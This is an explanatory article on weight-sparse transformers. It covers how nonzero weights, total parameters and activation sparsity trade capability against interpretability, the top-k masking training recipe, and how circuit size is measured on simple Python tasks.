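# Weight-sparse transformers: how nonzero weights, total parameters and activation sparsity trade capability against interpretability

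## What is a weight-sparse transformer, and why might it be easier to understand?

A weight-sparse transformer is a language model in which almost every weight is exactly zero. Weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training. Each one sets how strongly one part of the network affects another, so a weight of zero amounts to a missing connection. An ordinary, or dense, language model can have billions of weights, almost none of them zero, and nobody can follow a computation through that many connections by eye. Researchers build weight-sparse models in the hope that a person can follow the connections that remain.

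The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which algorithms a trained network runs. In the main test so far, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. They then searched each model for the few connections it needs for simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Their paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, came out in November 2025 and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

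### The parts of a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in code, symbols such as brackets. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. Most current language models use a neural network design called the transformer.

After training, a transformer uses the same weights for every input. Activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input using those weights, and they change from token to token. Much of the confusion about the word "sparse" comes from mixing up weights and activations.

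For each token the transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that vocabulary item, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out some rescaling, a layer does two things in turn to the vector h:

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

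Each layer only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of the layers' contributions. Each coordinate of the vector is called a residual channel. A model of width 2,048 has 2,048 residual channels for each token, and any information one layer passes to a later one must go through them.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately and computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the residual vector and b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. The matrix W₁ turns h into one number per neuron. The nonlinear function σ then pushes most negative values towards zero, and W₂ turns the resulting activations into an update for the residual stream. Each neuron therefore has one row of W₁, which lists the channels it reads and how strongly, and one column of W₂, which lists the channels it writes to.

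Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head computes three short vectors at every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head multiplies that token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and averages the values in those shares. Roughly, the match between query and key determines where the information comes from, and the value is the information itself. A head that helps to close a string might have keys that identify quotation marks and values that encode which kind they are. The coordinates of these three vectors are called attention channels.

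At the end, one more matrix turns the last residual vector into a score for each vocabulary item (a logit), and the scores become probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to lower the pretraining loss, which is the average of −ln p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For a single token, the loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9, 0.69 if p is 0.5, and 4.6 if p is 0.01. An average loss of 1.2 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.30. Researchers in this field use pretraining loss to measure capability, with lower loss meaning a more capable model. It is a rough measure, but they can compute it for any two models trained on the same kind of text.

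### Three quantities, counted in one matrix

If a model has 2,048 residual channels, the width Gao and colleagues used in most experiments, and a layer has 8,192 neurons, then the layer's matrix W₁ has 2,048 × 8,192 = 16,777,216 positions, one for each possible connection from a channel to a neuron. In a dense model, practically every position holds a nonzero number, and each neuron takes input from all 2,048 channels.

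If only 1 position in 100 is nonzero, about 168,000 weights remain, or about 20 connections per neuron. All 16.8 million positions in this matrix still count toward the model's total parameters, but only the 168,000 nonzero weights count toward its L0, the number of nonzero weights in the whole model. The name comes from mathematics, where the L0 "norm" of a list of numbers is the count of its nonzero entries.

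Either number can change while the other stays put:

| Version of the matrix | Positions | Nonzero weights | Connections per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 16.8 million | 16.8 million | 2,048 |
| 1 in 100 nonzero | 16.8 million | 168,000 | about 20 |
| Twice as wide, same L0 | 67.1 million | 168,000 | about 10 |
| Original width, 1 in 1,000 nonzero | 16.8 million | 16,800 | about 2 |

Doubling both the number of channels and the number of neurons quadruples the number of positions. If L0 stays at 168,000, the wider model has the same number of connections but more places to put them. The last row has the same density as the sparsest models in the OpenAI work, about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000.

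Activation sparsity, the third quantity, limits how many activations at a point in the network can be nonzero for a given token. Higher activation sparsity means fewer nonzero activations. Gao and colleagues generally allowed one in four to be nonzero, so 2,048 of 8,192 neurons would be active. A different 2,048 may be active for the next token, whereas a weight set to zero is zero for every token. Neither kind of sparsity implies the other. For example, a neuron with 20 connections could be active on every token, while one with thousands of connections could be inactive on nearly all of them.

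Most "sparse" language models in commercial use are mixture-of-experts models, which are sparse in a different sense. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes them as replacing a layer's single MLP with a set of smaller networks, the experts, and a gate that sends each token to a few of them. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical example, a recent Korean model with 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are used to process any one token. Its gate picks 8 of 256 experts. Each expert has 2,048 neurons, and each neuron can read all 7,168 channels of the residual stream. This design reduces computation per token, but each neuron still has as many connections as in any other dense model, so Gao and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as weight-dense.

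### Why dense weights are hard to read

It is hard to say what a single neuron in a dense model does, partly because it usually responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons or channels by spreading each concept over many of them.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a feature as a property of the input, such as "is written in French", that the network stores as a direction in activation space. A space with m dimensions has room for at most m perpendicular directions. If the network stores more than m features, some directions overlap, and a readout of one feature picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Interference does limited harm as long as features are rare, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

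The smallest case has two features sharing one channel, which carries the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. A neuron that passes on only positive values recovers the first feature, and a neuron with its sign flipped recovers the second. Both make errors only when the two features occur at once and partly cancel. As the features get rarer, the error shrinks to a vanishing fraction of their variance. Without the nonlinear step of dropping negative values, a readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Because neurons have this step, a network with more concepts than channels has good reason to put more than one concept in a channel.

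It is uncertain how much superposition occurs in large language models, although the term is used often. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. They point to work in which neurons came to respond to several unrelated features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Superposition has a second consequence, which is worse for anyone who wants to read weights. Even someone who knew every feature would find the connections between features scrambled, as *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains. For example, three features can be stored in two channels as arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other. If the next layer only passes each feature on, the ideal weights are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 between different features. But the actual strength of the connection between two features is the inner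 product of their arrows, which is 1 for a feature with itself and −½ for any two different features. The three connections from features to themselves are useful, and the other six are by-products of fitting three arrows into two dimensions. Olah and colleagues call such by-products interference weights. In a larger toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, they found useful weights and interference weights of the same sizes, so removing the small weights would not isolate the useful ones.

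For a while, the evidence for this came from toy models and suggestive patterns in real ones. Then Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) identified specific interference weights in a trained transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model, built at Anthropic, has one layer and 2.9 million weights. It can finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the last step is to predict "E" after "IN". The direct path from the current token through the residual stream to the output contributes to this prediction. The largest weight from "IN" on that path points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse.

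Such weights are hard to avoid. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, which gives 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million, pairs of a current token and a next token. All those pairs go through 256 residual channels, and the two matrices that set their strengths have only about 2.1 million entries in total. Training therefore cannot adjust each pair independently, and a change that helps one pair shifts others, sometimes by a large amount. This part of the finding is also hard to attribute to the tools, because tokens and outputs are known from the start and the "utions" weight is visible without extracting any features.

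Turner and colleagues scored each weight by how much it moves the model's output and by whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. They found helpful and harmful weights at every size. The "utions" weight is the largest in its group, yet its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential weights from the same token. For a feature that is strongly active only on line breaks, the weight from the line-break token is among the weak positive ones, so a reader who went by size would miss it. For a feature that marks Chinese text, though, the largest weights do point to the characters one would expect.

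Turner and colleagues tried measuring every weight in a model and deleting the useless ones. They wrote out all the direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs as separate weights, which turned 2.9 million weights into 331 million. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, but keeping just 1 percent, roughly as many as the original model had, made the model perform much worse. In a random sample, 47.6 percent of the weights lowered the loss on average. Even the lenient standard of keeping 90 percent of the total benefit would leave about 2.4 percent of the weights, or 8 million, nearly three times as many as in the original model. The researchers suspect that the problem is their choice of units and that the same model might look sparse in better ones, which nobody has found yet.

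### Readable features, unreadable connections

Researchers have usually responded to superposition by leaving the model as it is and building a more readable description of it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions match a concept that people can name. A transcoder does the same for a computation. It takes an MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output through a wide layer of features, few of which are active at a time. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders to match the real output closely while keeping the number of active features small. These goals conflict, so the match is never perfect.

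The most developed version is Anthropic's. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with transcoder features. Running on its own, this replacement made the same top prediction as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because it used prompts that the original got right but without great confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent in that model and 21.7 percent in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. For a single prompt, the researchers can make the replacement match the original exactly by adding the missing part back as an error term and holding the attention patterns fixed. But nobody has explained the computation in the error term, and holding attention fixed leaves out why the model attended where it did.

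A replacement model can also reach the right answer through a different computation from the original's. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders fitted layer by layer show features for Copenhagen and features for Denmark reinforcing one another across layers. Cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues prefer because they give shorter and simpler diagrams, collapse this interaction into features near the start of the network. If the interaction really happens in the model, the simpler diagram leaves it out.

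The connections between features remain dense because all the features read from and write to the same residual stream, so practically every feature has some connection to every later one. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that prompts the model to name a game, and many of them had no visible relation to games. They could get a sensible list by adding statistics about which features are active together. They mostly avoided the problem by tracing one prompt at a time, but even then a trimmed diagram often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

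These methods are still useful because they work, up to a point, on models that people use, which has not yet been shown for weight-sparse training. However, activation sparsity alone makes a model's units easier to understand but not the connections between them.

### The argument for few connections

Gao and colleagues propose limiting the model's connections during training, so that it has to learn its task with few of them from the start.

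Limiting the number of nonzero weights should untangle concepts, because a concept spread over many channels needs more of them. Suppose one neuron writes a concept into the residual stream and five later neurons read it. If the concept is spread over 200 channels, writing it takes 200 nonzero weights and reading it takes 1,000. If it sits in a single channel, writing and reading take six in total. A dense model has all its weights available anyway, so it gains nothing by using fewer. Under a fixed L0, the 1,194 extra weights have to be taken from elsewhere in the model, where they could have lowered the loss. Training should therefore favour concepts that occupy few channels. It should also favour representing a concept with one neuron instead of ten where one is enough, since each neuron needs its own set of connections.

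Fewer connections should also mean less interference. Two neurons in different layers are directly linked only if the later one reads a channel that the earlier one writes to. In a dense model they share all 2,048 channels, so the link is practically always there. If each neuron instead writes to 20 channels and reads from 20, chosen at random, only about 18 percent of pairs share a channel, and the rest have no direct connection. In the model that is twice as wide with the same L0, each neuron has about 10 connections each way, and the figure drops to about 2.5 percent. Training does not place connections at random, but the calculation suggests why the number of zero weights might matter.

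If this works, a person can read the model itself. The explanation consists of the neurons, channels and weights that do the computing, with no second network in between and no error term.

The argument still holds if superposition is not the only reason neurons look muddled. Even a model with room for every concept can store concepts along directions that don't line up with individual channels. Nothing discourages this in a dense model, but a limit on nonzero weights does, because connecting to a concept spread across several channels takes more of them.

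There are reasons to doubt that weight sparsity will eliminate superposition. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried to make models more readable by giving the MLP an activation function that makes neurons compete. More neurons became readable, but the losing neurons stayed weakly active and still carried many features at once, and a later normalisation step could amplify them again. The superposition had moved to where the constraint was weak. Limiting every weight matrix leaves fewer such places, but a model with 20 connections per neuron can still spread a concept across three or four shared channels. Gao and colleagues think a little superposition within small groups of nodes may simply be the better solution for a model, in which case training will keep producing it.

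This argument is a hypothesis, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the plain-language companion to the paper, calls it a bet. The bet is that a network may be simpler to understand if it has many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections instead of the usual thousands. A weight of zero needs no explanation, but *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that whether the remaining weights make sense is a separate question, which only experiments can settle.

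### Capability against circuit size

A model with almost no connections would be easy to understand but would predict badly, so any test of the hypothesis has to measure both how capable a model is and how easily people can understand it. Gao and colleagues measure capability by pretraining loss and interpretability by the size of the model's circuits. A circuit is the set of nodes (neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to residual channels) and connections that suffices for a task when the rest of the model is switched off. Its size is the number of connections it contains. They average this number over a set of simple tasks and treat a lower average as a sign that the model is more interpretable.

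Three invented models show how to compare on two measures at once:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 400 connections |
| B | 1.30 | 100 connections |
| C | 1.35 | 150 connections |

B has a lower loss and smaller circuits than C, so B dominates C. Judged on these two measures, there is no reason to choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A predicts better but B is easier to interpret. The models that no other model dominates, here A and B, form the Pareto frontier. Moving along the frontier from A to B makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. A new model with a loss of 1.15 and circuits of 80 connections would dominate all three and move the frontier.

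The second measure is circuit size, not sparsity. The researchers choose the sparsity before training and measure circuit size afterwards. A model with very few nonzero weights could still use most of them for every task, and its large circuits would then count against the hypothesis. If the researchers had plotted loss against the share of zero weights, sparse models would have been the interpretable ones by definition.

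Gao and colleagues' central claim is that lowering L0 while keeping the total parameter count fixed moves a model along the frontier, giving it smaller circuits but a higher loss. Raising the total parameter count moves the frontier itself, so larger models can be both more capable and easier to interpret. When they compared a weight-sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. They also report having had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights.

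## How is a language model trained with so few nonzero weights?

Ordinary training almost never produces a weight of exactly zero. Each update changes a weight slightly, and may take it from 0.003 to −0.002 without making it exactly zero. Gao and colleagues therefore use top-k magnitude masking. After every update, they keep the k entries with the largest magnitudes in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. Most of the other unusual choices in their training recipe help the model learn despite this masking or make the result easier to interpret.

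### One training step

Each training step begins as it would for a dense model. The model predicts the next tokens in a batch of text, and backpropagation computes a gradient for every weight, including the weights that are zero. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed.

An optimizer called AdamW then turns the gradients into updates. For each weight w with gradient g, it keeps two running averages, m and v, known as moments. With the settings in the OpenAI work, and leaving out a correction that matters only early in training, the update is:

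m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.95v + 0.05g²

w ← w − η · (m / (√v + ε) + 0.1w)

Here η is the learning rate, which scales all updates. Averaging the gradients in m smooths out noise from batch to batch. Dividing by √v makes step sizes more similar across weights with large and small gradients. The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

The masking comes after this update. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries, so a matrix with twice as many positions keeps twice as many nonzero weights. Here is one step on an invented matrix with three neurons, each reading four channels, where the target is 3 nonzero weights out of 12:

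| | Before the step | After the AdamW update | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.80, 0, 0, 0 | 0.78, 0.03, 0.02, −0.01 | 0.78, 0, 0, 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0, −0.50, 0, 0 | 0.01, −0.46, −0.15, 0.02 | 0, −0.46, −0.15, 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0.12 | −0.03, 0.06, 0.01, 0.10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The update makes all twelve entries nonzero, and the three largest in magnitude are 0.78, −0.46 and −0.15. Neuron 2 gains a connection to the third channel, where its weight was zero before. Neuron 3 loses its only connection, because that weight's magnitude, 0.10, is smaller than 0.15.

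The update raised neuron 3's second entry to 0.06, but masking reset it to zero, so the next update starts from zero again. A zeroed weight can return only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest weight that would otherwise survive. However, masking does not erase the moments. If the gradient at that position keeps the same sign, m builds up over several steps, and the proposed updates grow until one may be large enough.

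The value of ε also affects which weights return. It is normally a tiny number, such as 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero, but Gao and colleagues set it to 0.1. With a tiny ε, a weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 moves as far per step as one with a steady gradient of 1, because m and √v shrink together. With ε at 0.1, the weight with the larger gradient moves about 90 times as far. Zeroed weights that would reduce the loss a lot are therefore much more likely to return than those that would barely affect it.

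### Starting dense

Gao and colleagues start with a dense model and lower L0 linearly, a process called annealing, until it reaches the target halfway through training. Sparsity then stays fixed, although training can still remove or restore individual connections. They lower L0 gradually because a new model's weights are random, so masking in full from the first step would mostly keep the connections that happened to start out largest.

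For the 16.8-million-position MLP matrix from the previous section and a target of 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, the schedule gives these numbers:

| Training completed | Nonzero weights in the matrix | 1/√L0, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 million | 1 |
| 25% | 8.4 million | 1.4 |
| 45% | 1.7 million | 3.1 |
| 49% | 352,000 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 16,800 | 31.6 |

A linear decline removes the same number of weights at each step, so the share of remaining weights it removes grows as training proceeds. Between 49 and 50 percent of training, the matrix loses 95 percent of the nonzero weights it still has. This may be part of the reason the largest and sparsest models did better when the researchers stretched the decline over 80 percent of training.

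The last column matters because the learning rate is multiplied by 1/√L0. The rest of its schedule is conventional, with a warm-up from zero over the first 1 percent of training and a decay afterwards. The resulting learning rate rises slowly, climbs sharply as L0 approaches its target and then falls, a shape the researchers call a sharkfin. They added the factor because they found that sparser models need larger learning rates, and annealing gave no benefit without it.

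A rough calculation suggests why the factor should involve a square root. If a neuron adds up n inputs of similar size and random sign, the typical size of the sum grows with √n. With a hundredth of the inputs, the remaining weights have to be about ten times larger to produce an output of the same size. Raising the learning rate tenfold as well keeps the updates in proportion to the weights. With these larger updates, zeroed weights can still become larger than the remaining ones.

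Raising the learning rate while removing weights goes against older advice. *To prune, or not to prune* (2017), which raised the share of zeros gradually during training, warned that pruning at too high a learning rate may remove weights before they have reached good values. But it also found that networks can recover from a lot of damage. The performance of an image-recognition model on its way to 87.5 percent zeros nearly collapsed at one point, then recovered almost as quickly with further training. In the OpenAI recipe, half of the training remains when L0 reaches its target, and a wrongly removed weight can come back.

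It is unclear how long the dense phase needs to be. Gao and colleagues report that annealing over a large part of training helps substantially, but that schedules which dropped to the target within the first few steps reached a similar final loss. There is older evidence that the pattern of connections alone is not enough. In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) trained new networks from scratch using patterns found by pruning. These networks performed worse than those whose connections and weights had developed together.

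The schedule also had a bug that made the embeddings, the output matrix and the biases (the constant offsets) go from dense to sparse within a few steps in the middle of training, instead of gradually like the other weights. Fixing it made the models very slightly worse in both capability and interpretability, so the researchers left it in.

### How the architecture differs from GPT-2

OpenAI describes the models as similar to GPT-2, its language model from 2019, except that most of their weights are zero. They also differ from GPT-2 in several other ways. A typical model has 8 layers, a width of 2,048 and a context of 256 tokens, which covers a few dozen lines of code at most. Each layer has about 16.8 million weight positions in attention and 33.6 million in the MLP, for a total of roughly 400 million in the whole model. The download page for *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, one of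 the models OpenAI has released, likewise lists 0.4 billion parameters, including zeros.

**Normalisation.** A transformer rescales the residual stream vector before passing it to each attention or MLP block. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of all the channels and then divides by their standard deviation. This turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), so the three zeros become nonzero. The sparse models use RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square. It turns the same vector into (2, 0, 0, 0), so a zero can still mean that a channel carries nothing.

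RMSNorm also keeps the count of nonzero weights accurate. RMSNorm and LayerNorm both include a learned scale for each channel. With RMSNorm, one can multiply that scale into the next weight matrix without changing L0, because zeros stay zero. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, and folding that step into the matrix would subtract each row's average from every entry in the row, making nearly all the zeros nonzero.

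The masking also covers embeddings and biases. At a density of 1 in 1,000, a token's embedding has on average about two nonzero entries out of 2,048, so each token enters the residual stream through very few channels. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to score the next token. The sparse models use separate matrices, so a token can enter the model through some channels and get its score from others.

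**Attention heads.** Each head is 16 channels wide, compared with 64 in GPT-2. If the heads together are as wide as the residual stream, a layer has 128 of them. The researchers had the impression that a narrow head is more likely to do a single recognisable job. Narrow heads also slow computation, because graphics processors work best on large blocks.

**Attention sinks.** Because its attention shares normally add up to one, a head has to take information from somewhere even when nothing relevant has appeared. Some of the models give each head a learned number b that enters only the denominator:

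share of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ))

Here sⱼ measures how well the query matches the key of token j. If four tokens all have a score of 0, each would normally get 25 percent of the attention. If b is 3, each gets about 4 percent, and the head is mostly idle. Gao and colleagues found that sinks make attention circuits cleaner and hardly change the loss.

**Position.** GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its place in the text. Most of the sparse models omit these vectors, which makes little difference to the loss. They can still infer position to some extent, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. In some earlier experiments, the researchers put position into extra channels that the model could read but not write. This made activations inside the attention heads sparser and the models easier to interpret.

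**The bigram table.** Much of next-token prediction depends only on the current token. In Python, for example, "import" is nearly always followed by a space and a name. The models have a dense table with one number for each pair of current and next token, and they add the current token's row to the final scores. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. Some of the sparse models have an L0 (the count of nonzero weights) below one million, so if they include the table, L0 evidently excludes it.

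Each entry in this table is easy to read as the amount by which one token raises or lowers the score of another as its successor, even though the table seems to be an exception to weight sparsity. The table also removes a source of interference by giving each pair of tokens its own number, which leaves the sparse weights free for other things. In the tiny Anthropic model from the previous section, all such pairs had to share 256 channels. A later model by Drori goes further and combines a sparse core with a dense output matrix. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, it recovers more of the frontier than fully sparse training does.

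**A minimum number of connections.** In the matrix example above, neuron 3 lost all its inputs. To make such dead neurons rarer, the masking avoids leaving any neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights. This minimum raises the loss, and its effect on interpretability is unclear. The researchers are not sure they would use it again. They suspect that it keeps irrelevant neurons alive, which would make a random sample of neurons look less readable than it should. The minimum can also conflict with the sparsity target. If each neuron has 2,048 possible weights and only 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, the matrix averages only about two nonzero weights per neuron.

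A separate operation, AbsTopK, limits the number of nonzero activations by keeping only the quarter of values with the largest magnitude at each point in the network.

### The training data

The models learn from Python code generated by two of OpenAI's own models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. One part of the data has 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code, and the other has 25 billion tokens of code closer to the full range of Python. Some of the smaller experiments use only the simple part.

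The use of simple code follows TinyStories, a 2023 dataset of simple stories on which very small models learned to write coherent English. Gao and colleagues hoped that simple code would let interesting circuits appear in small models. They did not test this, so it is unknown how much of the models' interpretability comes from the data and how much from the sparse weights. Simple data could make circuits smaller in dense models too, so this is a bigger concern for the absolute circuit sizes than for the comparison between sparse and dense models.

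### What the ablations tested

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a method and train again to see what that part contributed. Gao and colleagues did this for most of the choices above, using models of width 256, 512 and 1,024. They trained each version at several learning rates, since a change can look bad merely because it needs a different one.

Gradient clipping was essential for stable training. It scales the whole gradient down whenever its root mean square exceeds 1, bringing it back to that limit, so one unusual batch cannot change the weights too much. The warm-up was critical at higher learning rates and substantially improved the best loss. Warming up over the first 5 or 10 percent of training worked slightly better than the usual 1 percent. Removing the bigram table made the loss worse, as expected if the sparse weights then had to store the same statistics.

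These experiments provide better evidence about capability than about interpretability, because the plotted results are losses. A change that doesn't affect the loss could still make circuits larger or smaller, and training on more tokens lowers the loss but generally makes circuits larger. The evidence that the narrow heads improve interpretability is anecdotal. The researchers ran many of their experiments at different times with slightly different settings, and they caution against comparing numbers across plots.

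### Learning which weights to keep

Magnitude is a crude guide to importance. A small weight on a channel with large values can matter more than a large weight on a channel that is nearly always zero. A more principled approach would add the number of nonzero weights to the loss and let training find the best compromise:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · L0

λ sets the penalty for each nonzero weight. The penalty is the same for a weight of 0.001 as for a weight of 10, and disappears only when the weight is exactly zero. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the optimizer can't use it to push weights toward zero.

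Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, got around this with random gates. Each weight w has a gate z between 0 and 1, and the network uses w · z. At every training step, the method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each gate and computes:

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

z = 1.2s − 0.1, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1

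Training adjusts α separately for each gate and keeps β fixed. The second line stretches s beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clips it to that range, so a gate is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. The probability that a gate is nonzero is sigmoid(log α + β log 11), which is about 0.77 when β is 0.5 and log α is 0. This probability changes smoothly with α, so the method can penalise the sum of the probabilities and train with gradient descent.

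After training, the fixed value 1.2 · sigmoid(log α) − 0.1, cut off in the same way, replaces the random gate. With the same settings, this value is zero only if log α is below about −2.4, where the random gate is already zero in 77 percent of draws. So a weight that was absent for most of training can be present in the finished model. Gale and colleagues drew attention to this mismatch after hundreds of attempts to use the method on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. Their models either kept their accuracy and had no zeros, or had zeros and did little better than guessing. Top-k masking avoids this mismatch and lets the researcher choose L0 exactly, whereas with a penalty the researcher chooses λ and finds out the resulting L0 only by training the model.

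Gao and colleagues compared the two methods on a toy language-modelling task. To help the penalty method, they started the gates with a random pattern of a chosen sparsity, whereas Louizos and colleagues start them all at about the same value. They also stopped the penalty from falling below a fixed minimum, because under strong penalties the models tended to switch off all their weights and stop learning. Even with these changes, the penalty method had a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

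A small difference on a toy task is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with a larger comparison on a real task. Gale and colleagues trained transformers to translate English into German with between 50 and 98 percent of the weights set to zero. The penalty and another learned method, variational dropout, produced the best models at low and medium sparsity. Magnitude pruning was best at high sparsity, and it trained 1.24 times as fast as the penalty method. Weight-sparse transformers are at the high end of this range or beyond it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports about 99 percent zeros for the OpenAI model it studied and about 98 percent for Drori's.

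The 2019 translation experiments also give some support for keeping the same fraction of weights in every matrix. The learned methods could choose how to distribute the weights, and kept more in the embeddings, MLPs and attention outputs and fewer in the query and value matrices. Magnitude pruning removed the same fraction from every matrix and still did better at high sparsity. An uneven split might still be better for interpretability, which these experiments did not measure.

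### Older methods of sparse training

Researchers had been removing small weights for decades, mostly to make networks use less memory and run faster, before anyone did it to make language models readable. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, reports that well-tuned magnitude pruning is probably the most practical method. The survey draws this conclusion from the experiments by Gale and colleagues, so it does not independently support their findings.

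Later methods were designed to avoid the dense phase. *Rigging the Lottery* (2019) introduced RigL, which starts with a random sparse network. At regular intervals, it drops the connections with the smallest weights and adds the same number where the gradient is largest at that moment. Top-k masking instead ranks new and existing weights together by magnitude at every step and keeps the largest.

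*Top-KAST* (2021) is closer to the OpenAI method because it also uses only the largest weights when the model makes predictions. It computes gradients for those weights and an additional set of candidates, so both the forward and backward passes stay sparse. It also stores the values of unused weights, whereas the OpenAI method discards them by setting the weights to zero. The OpenAI method computes gradients and moments for every position, so any zeroed weight can return at any step, but each training step takes at least as much compute as one for a dense model of the same size.

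## How is interpretability turned into a number?

Gao and colleagues measured a model's circuit size by writing 20 simple tasks and cutting the model down for each one until only a small circuit remained. They counted each circuit's edges, or nonzero weights, and took the geometric mean of the 20 counts as the model's score.

Smaller circuits are easier to check for completeness. Ideally, researchers would test every subset of a circuit's components, which they can do if the circuit is small enough. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives the example of a circuit of 26 attention heads from earlier work on dense models. Those heads have 67 million subsets, so researchers tested only a sample.

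### Twenty Python tasks

In each task, the model sees the beginning of a piece of Python code and has to choose between two ways to continue it. These are four of them:

| Task | What the model has to work out | Possible completions |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | Which kind of quotation mark opened it | `')` or `")` |
| Closing a list | How deeply the brackets are nested | `]` or `]]` |
| Set or string | Whether an earlier line created the variable as a set or a string | `.add` or `+=` |
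| Opening a file | Whether the file's name suggests reading or writing | `'r'` or `'w'` |

The prompts come in pairs with opposite answers. In the string task, the two prompts differ only in the opening quotation mark, so a circuit can't succeed by using anything else in the code. Gao and colleagues put an opening bracket before the quotation mark because this combination is always a single token, while a quotation mark alone can become part of different tokens.

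The researchers measure performance by task loss, which is calculated like pretraining loss but only on the correct completions of these prompts. An even guess between two answers gives a loss of 0.69. The usual target is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent on the right answer (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86).

The loss is an average over prompts, so a circuit can reach the target and still fail on some of them. If it assigns the right answer a probability of 99 percent on nine prompts and 24 percent on the tenth, its loss is still 0.15.

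### Mean ablation

To test a circuit, researchers have to switch off the rest of the model, and they need some value to put in place of each missing activation. Gao and colleagues use the node's average activation over the pretraining data, a method called mean ablation. If m is 1 for a node in the circuit and 0 for any other node, the rest of the model receives:

m · x + (1 − m) · μ

Here x is the node's actual activation and μ is its average. A node outside the circuit has the same value for every token of every prompt, so it carries no information about the input.

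For example, suppose a channel is 1 inside double-quoted strings, −1 inside single-quoted strings and 0 everywhere else. Mean ablation replaces it with its average, which is close to 0, so later layers get no information from it about the quotation mark. If a neuron is always close to 5, mean ablation leaves it at about 5 and barely affects later layers. Zero ablation, which sets it to zero, would remove a constant that those layers may depend on. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer mean ablation because it removes the variation that depends on the input but keeps each unit's average level.

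The choice of data for the average also matters. Yan and colleagues average over prompts from the task itself, so a removed unit still conveys whatever those prompts have in common, which in the string task could include the fact that a string is open. Gao and colleagues average over all the pretraining data, so a circuit that depends on this fact has to include the nodes that represent it.

Early experiments also used activation patching, which replaces a node's activation with its value on another prompt, here the other one in the pair. Good scores were much easier to get this way, but the circuits were missing important parts. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping the activation of a node that carries the name changes nothing, and the method leaves out the whole mechanism that copies the name.

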